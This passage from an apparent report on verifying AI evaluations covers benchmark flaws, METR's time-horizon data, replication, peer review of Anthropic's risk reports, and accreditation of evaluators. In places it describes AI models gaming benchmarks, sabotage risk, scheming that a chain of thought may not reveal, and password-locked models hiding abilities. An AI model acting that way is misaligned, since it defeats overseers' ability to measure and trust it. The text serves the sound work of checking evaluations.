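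The calculation assumes that the checker draws the items, since an evaluator could pick ones it is sure of. It also assumes that the checker recognises every error. If the checker misses one in five, the chance of finding any errors falls to 91%. If the checker uses the same faulty answer key as the evaluator, the chance may be close to zero.

Rechecking individual scores cannot show that the model had memorised the questions, that the evaluator threw away its worst runs, or that the test measures the wrong thing. In SWE-bench, for example, models try to fix faults in real software, and automatic tests check each fix. METR found in March 2026 that about half of the fixes that passed would not have been good enough for the projects to accept. The scoring program had applied its rules correctly, so rescoring the same fixes by those rules would have produced the same results.

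### Errors that outsiders found in benchmarks

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents a checklist for judging whether a benchmark's tasks and scoring are valid. In a valid task, a model succeeds if and only if it has the ability being tested, and valid scoring passes a model if and only if it has succeeded. The researchers applied the checklist to ten popular agent benchmarks and found that seven had flawed tasks, seven had flawed scoring, and all ten had weaknesses in how they reported results.

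τ-bench, which tests agents on customer service, deliberately includes some impossible tasks, such as changing a ticket that the airline does not allow anyone to change. An agent that returned empty responses passed these tasks and scored 38% overall, higher than an agent built on GPT-4o. On another benchmark, SWE-Lancer, an agent could score 100% without completing any task. KernelBench overstated how often models wrote correct code by 31 percentage points. Scoring errors in WebArena had a smaller effect, raising results by 5.2%.

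Zhu and colleagues could find these flaws because the benchmarks were open source. They chose popular benchmarks rather than a random sample, so seven out of ten is not an estimate for the whole field. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent to inspect 168 benchmarks. The agent found critical problems in more than a quarter of the tasks. When the researchers removed the faulty tasks from two leading benchmarks, average scores rose by nearly 10%. The flaws in those two benchmarks had lowered models' scores, unlike the τ-bench flaw, which had raised them.

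### METR's time horizons

METR's best-known measurement has attracted unusually close scrutiny from outside. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that METR predicts it will complete half the time. METR measures length by how long a human expert takes. It runs each model several times on more than 200 tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

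Here t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%.

METR keeps most of its tasks private, but its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* links to the analysis code and raw data and lists dated updates. An update from March 3, 2026 corrects a mistake in the fitting procedure, which had penalised steep curves and so made every curve too shallow. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026).

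The same post describes how much other defensible choices matter. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, but at only 7 hours 11 minutes when it left out the public tasks. Anthropic said it had not trained on those tasks, and METR suspected that the difference came from a few tasks of a kind the model is good at. METR also altered the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. The estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the change improved the model's results, because a few failures on very easy tasks flatten the curve and raise the estimate for hard ones.

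Outsiders have used the published material to question METR's tasks, statistics and forecasts. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* traced 35 of the 46 task groups in one part of the test through METR's online repository, and found that eleven had public solutions that models might have seen in training. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 models. They found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, so a rise in the horizon from three minutes to 30 is a much smaller advance than one from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold. Their curves also predicted results on unseen tasks better than METR's. They did not dispute that horizons had grown exponentially.

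*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that exponential and faster-than-exponential growth fit the data equally well, though they lead to very different forecasts. The post also argues that METR overstated horizons at 80% reliability roughly tenfold. METR staff replied in the comments that the critic had misunderstood which quantity their method estimates. The critic conceded this, but they still disagreed about the size of the gap. The critic also refitted the models after a METR researcher pointed to earlier data. Because the data were open, each side could test the other's argument without access to the AI models.

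Even so, critics largely overlooked that METR had no usable human times for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's estimate instead. In the same discussion, a statistician who works with METR said that only about five of the 30 longest tasks had human times, and was surprised that so few critics had raised this. The published data marks which times are estimates. Readers will miss more in a report that few people read than they did in this chart, which is one of the most debated in AI.

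### How often results replicate

Checking by hand is slow. *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* (2026) describes an earlier project in which researchers spent more than eight person-years on nearly 750 papers about AI in cybersecurity. They got 46% of the published materials to run, and only 20% of the code they tested reproduced the results in the corresponding paper.

AI agents now do some of this checking. In *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026), an agent based on GPT-5.6 Sol repeated the analyses in 20 papers on cancer statistics and reproduced 1,694 of 2,190 claims (77%). Problems with the data caused about 60% of the failures, vague descriptions of the analysis 11%, and the agent's errors 11%.

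Reproducing a result depends heavily on what the original researchers release. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four AI agents could reproduce one central result from each of 100 machine-learning papers. The best agent succeeded with 41% of the papers that came with code, data and a trained model. The best rate was 27% when the trained model was missing and 15% when the code was missing. None of the agents used one of the strongest models of 2026, and most stopped with much of their computing budget unused, so the drop between the groups is more informative than the rates themselves. That drop is a strong argument for publishing code as well as a description of the method.

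A failed replication by an AI agent is weak evidence against the original result. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) describes an agent that failed to replicate several results its developers were confident in. Suppose 90% of published results are right, and an agent reproduces 80% of the right ones and 5% of the wrong ones. A successful replication then raises the chance that a result is right from 90% to 99%, while a failed one raises the chance that it is wrong from 10% to only 35%. Human checkers can therefore accept most successes and spend their time on the failures. Salunkhe and colleagues note that the organisers of a replication challenge at the ICML 2026 conference did something similar by rechecking every case in which an agent claimed to have refuted a paper.

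Agents can also look for faults in a test without running any model on it. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found twelve faults that the creators of one scientific benchmark later confirmed. Checking 50 complex biology tasks this way cost less than $15.

### Secrets, retired models and missing readers

Some material is too dangerous to publish. A full set of test questions about making a pathogen more harmful, or a working method for getting around a model's safeguards, would help the people evaluators are trying to stop. Developers' secrecy can also prevent others from checking results. According to *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026), Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment for Claude Mythos Preview, and two outside bodies published evaluations of it. Outsiders still could not reproduce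 the main safety claims, because Anthropic had redacted key sections and relied heavily on internal methods.

Publishing even harmless test questions can make later results less trustworthy, because later models may memorise them. The Canadian institute concludes that evaluators must withhold a large share of a test to reduce this risk substantially. An evaluator can limit the risk by publishing a few representative questions now and the rest when it retires the test.

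A developer may also withdraw a model, after which nobody outside the company can run it. Published transcripts are the best remedy because they let checkers rescore the old answers and refit the statistics, as METR's critics did. Checkers still cannot find out whether a different prompt would have produced a better answer.

The most serious limit is that other people might not check the published methods and data. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) examined ten AI safety papers in a pilot study, and none cited an independent replication or outside audit of its main claim. If checking 60 items has a 95% chance of revealing an error, but there is only a 10% chance that anyone rechecks an evaluator's report, the chance of finding the error is less than 10%. METR's work gets checked because it is famous, while a new evaluator could publish everything without anyone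 checking it.

As with redacted reports, an evaluator can address several of these limits by showing the full material to a trusted rechecker in confidence. The rechecker could draw 60 items, mark them independently and publish the number of errors without revealing any questions. The Canadian paper suggests government institutes for work with sensitive data, and STREAM already accepts a statement from such an institute in place of details a report must omit. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) explores cryptographic and hardware methods that could protect both a developer's model and an evaluator's questions during a test.

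A small evaluator could start by asking another team to recheck its work in exchange for the same service. Two teams that depend on each other's goodwill may be lenient, so the agreement should let each publish whatever it finds. Otherwise, readers will hear only about the rechecks that went well.

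## Peer review and named outside reviewers

A checker who rescores 60 answers can find marking errors, but will not notice that the evaluator asked the wrong question or drew a conclusion its results do not support. Finding those faults takes an expert who reads the whole report critically. Journals and conferences organise this through peer review. An evaluator can also arrange it directly by asking experts to comment on a draft or letting another organisation publish a review.

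### How a review works

At NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, researchers submit papers by a fixed deadline. The organisers assign each paper to several anonymous volunteers and try to exclude anyone who has recently worked with the authors. The reviewers read the paper and can look at any accompanying code, but they do not have to run it. They write comments and give a score, and may change their minds after the authors reply. Authors who ignore a reasonable request risk rejection. A senior reviewer, called the area chair, then recommends acceptance or rejection, and the programme chairs decide.

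An evaluator that invites its own reviewers makes all of these decisions itself. It can send them the full data or only a summary, and it can ignore their advice. A reviewer who objects can do little except ask the evaluator to leave their name out. But when another organisation publishes its own review, readers can see the objections even if the author rejects them.

| | Conference or journal | Reviewers invited by the author | Published review by another organisation |
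|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the reviewers | Editors or organisers | The author | Often the author, who invites the organisation |
| What they see | The paper and any attached code or data | Whatever the author sends | Whatever the two sides agree, sometimes including private material |
| What they can demand | Changes, under threat of rejection | Nothing | Answers to questions, if the agreement allows it |
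| What readers see | The paper, and at some venues the reviews | Usually just the names | The review, apart from any redactions |
| Who settles a disagreement | Editors or programme chairs | The author | Nobody; both documents stand |

Conference review is slow compared with the pace of AI releases. NeurIPS takes about four months from submission to decision. METR published a summary of its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, and OpenAI launched the model's successor in September, so a conference decision on those tests would have come too late for most readers. Peer review is more useful for a method that an evaluator will apply to many models.

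### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic publishes risk reports in which it argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR's *Updates*, a list of its publications, includes five reviews of these reports. Those reviews are of a developer's work, but outside reviewers could check an evaluator's report in the same way.

| Published | Subject | What METR worked from |
|---|---|---|
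| October 28, 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Unredacted drafts, an internal review, sample test data, written answers, calls with staff |
| March 12, 2026 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | The unredacted report, a draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions |
| May 8, 2026 | Whether Opus 4.6 could automate research | The public report and private details of a staff survey and internal monitoring |
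| October 20, 2026 | Misalignment in high-stakes settings | Anthropic's internal version of the August report |
| November 5, 2026 | Automated research | The private version of the August report and extensive internal data |

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) gives the fullest account of the process. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage, such as undermining safety research or poisoning a later model's training data. On August 20, 2025, it gave a small METR team the full draft and a copy with the planned redactions. The team could question Anthropic's staff in a shared chat channel and could ask Apollo Research what it had found when testing an early version of Opus 4.

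METR then sent Anthropic a checklist of the assumptions behind METR's judgement. One was that nobody had trained the model to hide a dangerous ability. Another was that training had not penalised the model for mentioning deception or other bad behaviour in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. METR wanted to test Anthropic's replies by interviewing employees who had not read them. Anthropic allowed this, but METR managed only one interview before publication. That employee's account broadly matched the company's.

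The checklist exposed a mistake. Anthropic first replied that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, the company investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The correction mattered because Anthropic's case relied partly on the idea that a model's chain of thought would reveal any scheming.

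METR's main disagreement concerned the same idea. It thought Opus 4 might pursue bad aims by something like instinct, without writing them down, though it considered this unlikely in a model of such limited ability. It agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 23 issues, and the final version listed 12. Anthropic had dealt with many of the original issues, though METR had also added some.

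METR still had to take a good deal on trust, including estimates it could not verify of how much Anthropic had scaled up training from one model to the next. Those estimates supported the claim that abilities had not jumped. METR could not publish the checklist answers either, so readers have to trust its account of them. It acknowledged that the process would not be reliable if a developer tried to game it.

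### Agreement for other reasons

A reviewer can agree with a conclusion but reject the argument for it, as METR did in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had concluded, mainly from a survey of 16 employees, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The survey's crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 40% would have given the same answer as one who put it at zero.

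Anthropic contacted the five people who initially gave a different answer to clarify what they meant, but did not contact colleagues whose answers were reassuring. METR warned that people may feel more pressure to play down a risk in a conversation than in a survey, though it saw no sign of strong pressure here. Anthropic then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR learned from private correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so the accurate result was fifteen answers below 50% and one unknown.

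METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. Customers had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report that it had largely automated a field of research, and METR's own tests also suggested that the risk was low. A headline saying that METR agreed with Anthropic would have been true, but it would have wrongly implied that METR based its agreement on the survey.

METR published one review of Anthropic's report as it stood and another that allowed for the corrections it expected. In its summary, METR (2026) recommended the first, which records the miscounted answer. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) likewise has a separate version for each of two drafts. This is an improvement on 2025, when readers learned how many issues had been dropped from the review but could not see most of them.

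Anthropic could have vetoed the entire May review. METR said it wanted to limit the company to redactions in future, but Anthropic still had the veto in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed the veto at the top of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and added that Anthropic had made no redactions and had not caused them to change any conclusion. An unused veto can still make a reviewer cautious. A veto can also leave readers with only the reviews a developer was willing to see published. METR had some protection in May because Anthropic let it say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if none had appeared.

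METR also questioned the wording of Anthropic's August 2026 report. Anthropic had told the public that AI had not yet made its research twice as fast, and Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) repeated the claim on August 14. Using figures from the private version, METR thought "roughly two" would have told readers more, as Brinsa reported. METR's review, published on November 5, nearly twelve weeks after the news story, agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A conference reviewer with only the public text would not have had the figures needed to question the wording in this way.

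### Who reviews METR

Anthropic reads METR's reviews before publication, and its comments led Jurkovic and colleagues to improve part of their method. A developer knows its own systems best and may spot mistakes that nobody else would. But it has more reason to point out mistakes that make it look bad than ones that make it look good, so the published review may still contain errors in its favour.

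Other outsiders can check very little. Critics could refit METR's time horizons because the data were public. Gyges could question METR's ties to Anthropic from public sources, but could not see the private survey or the checklist answers. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, was best placed to confirm METR's November assessment, but he is an executive of the company METR assessed. Brinsa reported that McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check.

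METR's staff provide some internal criticism. The team behind the November assessment was not unanimous about its main estimate, and METR disclosed the split. Knowing how many disagreed, and why, would help readers.

METR could pay for more outside scrutiny, since it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. A reviewer chosen by neither METR nor Anthropic could examine, say, one in five of METR's reviews, picked at random after METR had finished them. METR would not know which reviews would be picked, so it would have to prepare all of them for inspection. Anthropic would have to consent to the plan.

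The choice of METR is also open to question. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, writes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects members of the company's board, can request an external review but had not done so. A reviewer picked by the trust would owe less to Anthropic's management. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) contains another review of its misalignment section, written by Claude. A model may well find mistakes in a long document, but a developer's own model cannot independently review that developer.

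### Whether reviewers find errors

METR's reviews show that reviewers can catch errors, but not how many they miss. Medical researchers have measured this by planting errors in papers. In *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers and Asking Them to Sign Their Reports*, Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) took a paper that the BMJ, a British medical journal, had already accepted and added eight weaknesses. They sent it to 420 reviewers, and the 221 who replied mentioned two of the eight on average. Asking randomly chosen reviewers to sign their reports made no difference to how many weaknesses they found.

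Schroter and colleagues (2008) reported a larger trial in *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* They assigned 607 BMJ reviewers to one of two kinds of training or to none, and sent them three papers, each with nine major errors and five minor ones. Reviewers found an average of 2.6 major errors in the first paper, 2.7 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Training had only a small effect. The error reviewers caught most often was a biased method of assigning patients to treatments. Over 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection noticed it, compared with fewer than 40% of the others.

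Finding 2.6 errors out of nine is a detection rate of about 29%. If every error were equally easy to find and reviewers worked independently, the chance that at least one of three reviewers would catch a given error would be

1 − (1 − 0.29)³ ≈ 64%

Some errors are harder to find than others. Suppose each reviewer has a 55% chance of noticing each of half the errors and a 3% chance of noticing each of the other half. The average is still 29%, but three reviewers will now catch only about 50% of the errors, and five will catch about 56%. An evaluator gains more from adding a second reviewer with different skills, such as a statistician alongside a biologist, than from adding several who would all notice the same errors.

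Comparing two reviewers' lists of errors can also give a rough estimate of how many errors both missed. Suppose that, working separately, one finds six errors and the other finds five, with three on both lists. The estimated total is 6 × 5 / 3 = 10. Together they have found eight different errors, so perhaps two remain. Ecologists use this method to estimate animal populations, and software engineers have used it to estimate the number of faults in programs. The estimate will be too low if both reviewers tend to find the easy errors.

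### Whether reviewers agree

NeurIPS has twice tested how consistent its decisions are, first in 2014, when two separate committees reviewed the same 166 papers. Cortes and Lawrence ran that experiment and revisited it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). The committees disagreed about 43 papers, or 26%. Most submissions are rejected, so much of their agreement was about rejections. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected about 57%. If both had accepted the same share of papers at random, the figure would have been about 77%.

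The organisers repeated the exercise in 2021 with 882 papers. Beygelzimer and colleagues (2023) analysed the results in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* and found that it had not, by this measure. The committees disagreed on 23% of the papers, and about half of those accepted by one committee would have been rejected by the other.

These experiments measured agreement about acceptance, which depends on how new and important a paper seems as well as whether it is correct. Two committees could find the same errors and still disagree about whether the work was exciting enough. An evaluation can be useful without being new, so a rejection is little evidence that its results are wrong. Nor does acceptance do much to show that the results are right, since another committee might well have rejected the paper.

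A review like METR's can probably find more than the medical trials suggest. The BMJ's reviewers had only a manuscript, while METR had more than two months in 2025, private documents and staff who answered questions. But a reviewer of a medical trial knows what a sound trial looks like. Cotra points out that when AI companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to game those tests, so competent reviewers of an AI risk report may disagree about what counts as an error. Nobody has published what share of errors reviewers catch in such reports, although an evaluator could estimate it by planting a few errors in the draft it sends them and removing those errors before publication.

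### What a reviewer's name adds

A named reviewer has a reputation to lose if the report turns out to be careless. Readers can also look up the person's employer, past work and friends in the field, which they cannot do for an anonymous reviewer. The trials give only weak support to the idea that signing makes reviewers more careful, though it seems a reasonable thing to expect.

In *Effect of open peer review on quality of reviews and on reviewers' recommendations*, van Rooyen and colleagues (1999) sent BMJ papers to pairs of reviewers and asked one in each pair, chosen at random, to reveal their name to the paper's authors. Editors and authors rated the reviews on a five-point scale. Reviews by identified reviewers averaged 3.09 and those by anonymous reviewers 3.06, which is no real difference. However, 35% of the reviewers asked to reveal their names declined to review, compared with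 23% of the others.

Walsh and colleagues (2000) found more of an effect in *Open peer review*, a trial at the British Journal of Psychiatry. About 76% of reviewers agreed to sign. Using only these reviewers, the researchers randomly assigned 408 manuscripts to signed or unsigned review. Signed reviews were better and more polite, and they took longer to write, but they were also more likely to recommend publication. The trial cannot show how the 24% who refused would have behaved if made to sign.

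In both trials, only the authors learned the reviewers' names. A third trial is closer to naming reviewers in a public report. In it, van Rooyen and colleagues (2010) told some BMJ reviewers that their signed reviews might appear online. Those reviewers spent about 25 minutes longer on their reviews, with no important change in quality, and many of the people invited refused to take part. Naming reviewers makes them easier to hold to account, but it may discourage some critics and make others kinder.

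A reviewer's name does not prove that anyone checked the data. In May 2020 The Lancet, a leading medical journal, published a peer-reviewed study of the drug hydroxychloroquine in about 96,000 Covid-19 patients, using data from a company called Surgisphere. When outsiders raised doubts, Surgisphere refused to give independent reviewers the full dataset, and three of the four authors retracted the paper within two weeks of publication. Well-known reviewers would not have helped if they had also read the manuscript without asking for the records.

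### How named review goes wrong

An evaluator that picks its own reviewers will often pick people who like its work. Journals that let authors suggest reviewers have had this problem. *Differences in Review Quality and Recommendations for Publication Between Peer Reviewers Suggested by Authors or by Editors* (Schroter et al., 2006) compared 788 reviews of 329 papers at ten medical journals. Reviewers suggested by authors wrote reviews of about the same quality as reviewers suggested by editors did, but were more likely to recommend acceptance.

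Evaluators can also choose which reviewers to name after seeing their reviews. Suppose a report has a serious flaw, and each expert independently has a 30% chance of missing it and approving the report. If the evaluator asks five experts and names only those who approve, there is a 47% chance it can name at least two. Readers can guard against this only if the evaluator says how many people it asked and how many objected.

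Readers may also take a list of reviewers' names as an endorsement. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors advises journals to get written permission from people thanked in a paper, because readers may infer that those people support its conclusions. The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, name the reviewers of their reports but state that the reviewers were not asked to endorse the conclusions and did not see the final draft. An independent coordinator also checks that the authors have considered every comment. A small evaluator could ask an expert at another organisation to do this check.

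Even an honest endorsement can mislead if nobody says what it covers. Anthropic's February 2026 report had two sections on chemical and biological weapons, and METR stated that it had not reviewed them. Without that note, a reader could easily have thought that METR's agreement about automated research applied to weapons too. The August report is 186 pages long, which makes it even harder to review in full.

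Some of the best-informed critics will not sign their reviews. In a field with only a few leading developers, an expert who publicly criticises one of them may lose model access, a contract or a future job. The same expert might hesitate to criticise METR, which could be a future employer or collaborator. A coordinator can help by keeping the critic's name private, checking for conflicts of interest and passing on the objections. Anonymous objections are more useful to readers than signed praise, but readers should still give unnamed reviewers less weight than named ones, because they must rely on the coordinator's word.

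### What a review statement should contain

The statement that opens Jurkovic and colleagues' review is a good start. In a few lines it gives the scope, the access, Anthropic's powers over the text and the effect of its comments. A full statement should answer five questions:

- **Who reviewed the report?** It should name the reviewers, say who chose them, and give the number of people who declined or asked to remain anonymous.
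- **What did they see?** A reviewer who read a summary can support much less than one who had the transcripts and the scoring program.
- **What did they not check?** This covers whole sections as well as steps such as rerunning the model.
- **What ties do they have?** Fees, shares, recent jobs and close friendships matter, both with the developer and with the evaluator.
- **Where do they still disagree?** Reviewers should write this part themselves, and the evaluator should not edit it.

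The evaluator can add a list of the main criticisms and what it did about each. METR published something similar in October 2025, a summary of its recommendations for OpenAI's safety experiments on the gpt-oss models and how OpenAI followed them up.

An invented example for a test with 400 questions shows how short such a statement can be:

Priya Raman, a statistician we chose, read the full draft and the scoring program. She drew 60 answers at random, marked them again and found two errors, which we corrected. She did not rerun the model, look for the questions in its training data or see the two paragraphs the developer redacted. We paid her a fixed fee. She worked for the developer until 2024. We asked three other people. Two had no time, and the third sent criticisms but did not want to be named. We print those criticisms below with our replies. Raman thinks our questions cover too few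 languages to support our second conclusion. Her comment follows in her own words.

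## Accreditation and proficiency testing of evaluators

An accreditor assesses the organisation that writes the reports, whereas a named reviewer assesses a single report, and the accreditor reassesses the organisation every year or so. A reader who trusts the accreditor can place some trust in every report within the accredited field without looking up who reviewed it. Governments could also rely on outside evaluators without vetting each one themselves. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, includes accreditation among twelve measures for building a market in outside evaluation.

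### Who checks whom

Accreditation starts with a standards body, which writes down what a competent organisation should do. The main ones are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which publish many standards jointly. An accreditation body, such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) in Britain or Cofrac in France, then assesses organisations against the standard. The accredited organisations test or certify things for their own customers.

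A dairy, for example, may send milk to a laboratory that counts bacteria. UKAS assessors check that the laboratory counts properly, but they never test the dairy's milk.

Accreditation bodies also assess one another, and those that pass accept each other's decisions. The two associations that ran this system merged into the Global Accreditation Cooperation on 1 January 2026 (Singapore Accreditation Council, 2026). The final check in this system is therefore peer review among accreditors, who have expertise but also share an interest in accreditation's reputation.

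### One accreditation from start to finish

Suppose an evaluator with four staff tests how much language models know about chemistry and wants accreditation as a testing laboratory. The stages below follow the Singapore Accreditation Council's *SAC-SINGLAS 001* (2026), the rules of a national laboratory scheme, with details typical of accreditors elsewhere.

The evaluator first applies for accreditation for a defined scope, such as "multiple-choice tests of chemistry knowledge in text-only language models, by method C-3". Its tests of AI agents would fall outside that scope, even if the same people ran them. Readers can easily miss this, because the evaluator may mention its accreditation on its website without stating the scope.

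The accreditor then reads the evaluator's procedures to learn who may change the scoring program and how staff record the model version and handle complaints and conflicts of interest. A preliminary assessment can reveal gaps before the full one.

In the full assessment, assessors watch the staff run a test. They also pick an old report and trace one of its figures back through the logs to the model's raw answers. Accreditors also watch certifiers at work. In a UKAS pilot for certifiers of AI management systems, UKAS assessors observed them in Britain, the United States, China and India.

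The evaluator corrects any failures the assessors find, and the accreditor decides whether to grant accreditation. UKAS normally visits every year after that and repeats the full assessment every fourth year. If it finds serious problems, it can suspend the accreditation, narrow its scope or withdraw it. The Singapore scheme also provides for non-routine assessments and has a procedure for laboratories that dispute a finding.

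Accreditation with annual visits suits methods that change slowly, but an AI evaluator may rewrite its harness several times between visits. Some accreditors offer a flexible scope, which lets a laboratory modify its methods within agreed limits, but this makes the accreditor depend more on the laboratory's own judgement.

### Which standard fits an AI test

Cofrac's *Testing (excluding medical examinations)* shows which of the older standards applies to which activity. The newest standard in the table, ISO/IEC 42006, dates from 2025 and is specific to AI.

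| Standard | Who has to meet it | Possible use in AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing and calibration laboratories | Running a defined test on a model and reporting the score with its uncertainty |
| ISO/IEC 17020 | Inspection bodies, which examine something and judge whether it meets requirements | Judging whether a developer's safeguards meet a rule |
| ISO/IEC 17043 | Organisers of proficiency tests | Giving several evaluators the same task and comparing their results |
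| ISO/IEC 42006 | Bodies that certify AI management systems | Checking how a company governs its use of AI |

ISO/IEC 17025 fits model testing best. It requires a laboratory to validate any method it develops, estimate the uncertainty of its results and keep enough records to repeat the work. It fits METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports less well, because METR weighs documents and interviews as well as scores. These reviews are closer to inspection, or to the work of bodies that verify other people's claims, which ISO/IEC 17029 covers.

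ISO/IEC 42006 covers certifiers that check companies against ISO/IEC 42001, a standard about policies, responsibilities and risk assessments. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from Schellman. The certificate is evidence about how Anthropic manages AI, but it doesn't show what a particular Claude model can do.

### Proficiency testing

An assessor who watches staff follow a procedure still does not know whether they get the right answer. In a proficiency test, an organiser gives several evaluators the same thing to measure, then works out a z-score for each:

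z = (evaluator's result − reference value) / accepted standard deviation

The accepted standard deviation is the amount by which the organiser expects competent evaluators to differ. Suppose the organiser asks what share of a set of tasks a certain model can complete. The reference value is 50% and the accepted standard deviation is 4 percentage points. One evaluator reports 62%, so

z = (62 − 50) / 4 = 3

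A z-score between −2 and 2 is usually considered satisfactory. A score between 2 and 3 in either direction is a warning. If the score is 3 or more in either direction, the evaluator has to find the cause, correct it and consider whether earlier reports contain the same error.

If competent evaluators' results follow a normal distribution with that spread, only about one in 370 will be 3 or more standard deviations out by chance. A warning is weaker evidence of a problem, because about one result in 22 will be at least 2 standard deviations out. A competent evaluator that takes part in 20 independent rounds therefore has a 61% chance of at least one warning.

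The organiser can make the test meaningless by choosing a standard deviation so large that everyone passes, or it can choose one too small for the subject. Repeated runs of the agent benchmark LiveMCPBench, for example, suggest that chance alone produces a standard deviation of about five points. If the organiser set the accepted standard deviation at four points, roughly one careful evaluator in ten would receive a warning or worse for a single run. The organiser could avoid this by asking for the average of five runs.

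AI evaluators also face a difficulty that chemists do not. The evaluator that reported 62% may have been better than the others at eliciting the model's ability, as OpenAI was with GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3. The organiser therefore has to either prescribe the harness and settings, or state that it is testing elicitation skill and treat a high score differently from a low one.

### Where a reference value could come from

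An organiser testing water laboratories can add a known amount of lead to the samples. There is no equally direct way to give a language model a known level of scientific ability, but there are four partial substitutes.

The closest equivalent is a model with a planted property. Researchers have trained "password-locked" models, which show an ability only when the prompt contains a password. The organiser can measure the model's score with the password, then see how much of that score each evaluator recovers without the password. This would test elicitation well, though a real model's hidden abilities may be harder or easier to elicit than planted ones.

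For automatic graders, human experts can supply the reference marks. The organiser sends each evaluator, say, 500 AI responses that experts have already marked, and the evaluator's grader marks them again. Failure-First would have learned from such a test not to trust its small grading model.

An organiser could also run a fixed open-weight model hundreds of times in a prescribed harness. The average score would be a precise reference for those conditions, though it would not establish how dangerous the model is. A model behind a company's API is less suitable, because the company can change it between evaluators' runs.

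The cheapest reference value is the participants' own typical result. It fails when most of them make the same mistake, such as using a wrong answer key, and the evaluator that noticed the mistake would get the worst z-score. Shared mistakes are more likely if evaluators think alike, as Kalkar and colleagues fear they do.

A consensus value also needs more participants than the field can easily provide. ISO 13528, the standard for the statistics of proficiency testing, treats the uncertainty of a reference value as negligible if it is below 0.3 of the accepted standard deviation, which is 1.2 points in the example. The uncertainty of a robust average of n results is about 1.25 × 4 / √n points, so the organiser would need 18 evaluators. With fewer, it should widen the denominator to include the reference's own uncertainty, u:

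z′ = (62 − 50) / √(4² + u²)

If u is 3 points, z′ is 2.4, and the same result of 62% brings a warning instead of a call for action.

Government institutes have come nearest to proficiency testing in the joint exercises of their international network. In the first, in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. A 2025 exercise, described in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, tested two open-weight models with more than 6,000 prompts in ten languages. People and a language model both judged the answers, and the language model's judgments varied in reliability. The institutes contributed mainly in their own languages, so a difference between the Japanese and Kiswahili results might come from the tested model or from the people who judged its answers.

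Another 2025 exercise tested AI agents for fraud, cyberattacks and leaks of sensitive information. Its participants chose to focus more on problems of method than on the results. None of these exercises was a proficiency test, because nobody set a reference value or scored the institutes against one. They show that evaluators in several countries can agree on a model and a set of tasks. Comparing the evaluators would also require every institute to run the same tasks in the same language and publish its scores separately.

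### A well-run test of the wrong thing

An agent that returned empty responses scored 38% on τ-bench, a customer-service test. Suppose an accredited laboratory tests the same agent, records every setting, repeats the run and reports the uncertainty correctly. If other laboratories also get 38%, all the z-scores will be close to zero. An assessor could find nothing wrong with any of the laboratories, but the score would still mislead readers into thinking that an agent that does nothing can handle more than a third of customers' requests.

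The central objection to accrediting AI evaluators now is that accreditation doesn't show that their methods work. Forensic science provides a precedent. In 2016 the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology reviewed methods such as bite-mark comparison and found that some lacked evidence that they worked at all. It concluded that accreditation, certification and proficiency testing could not substitute for such evidence.

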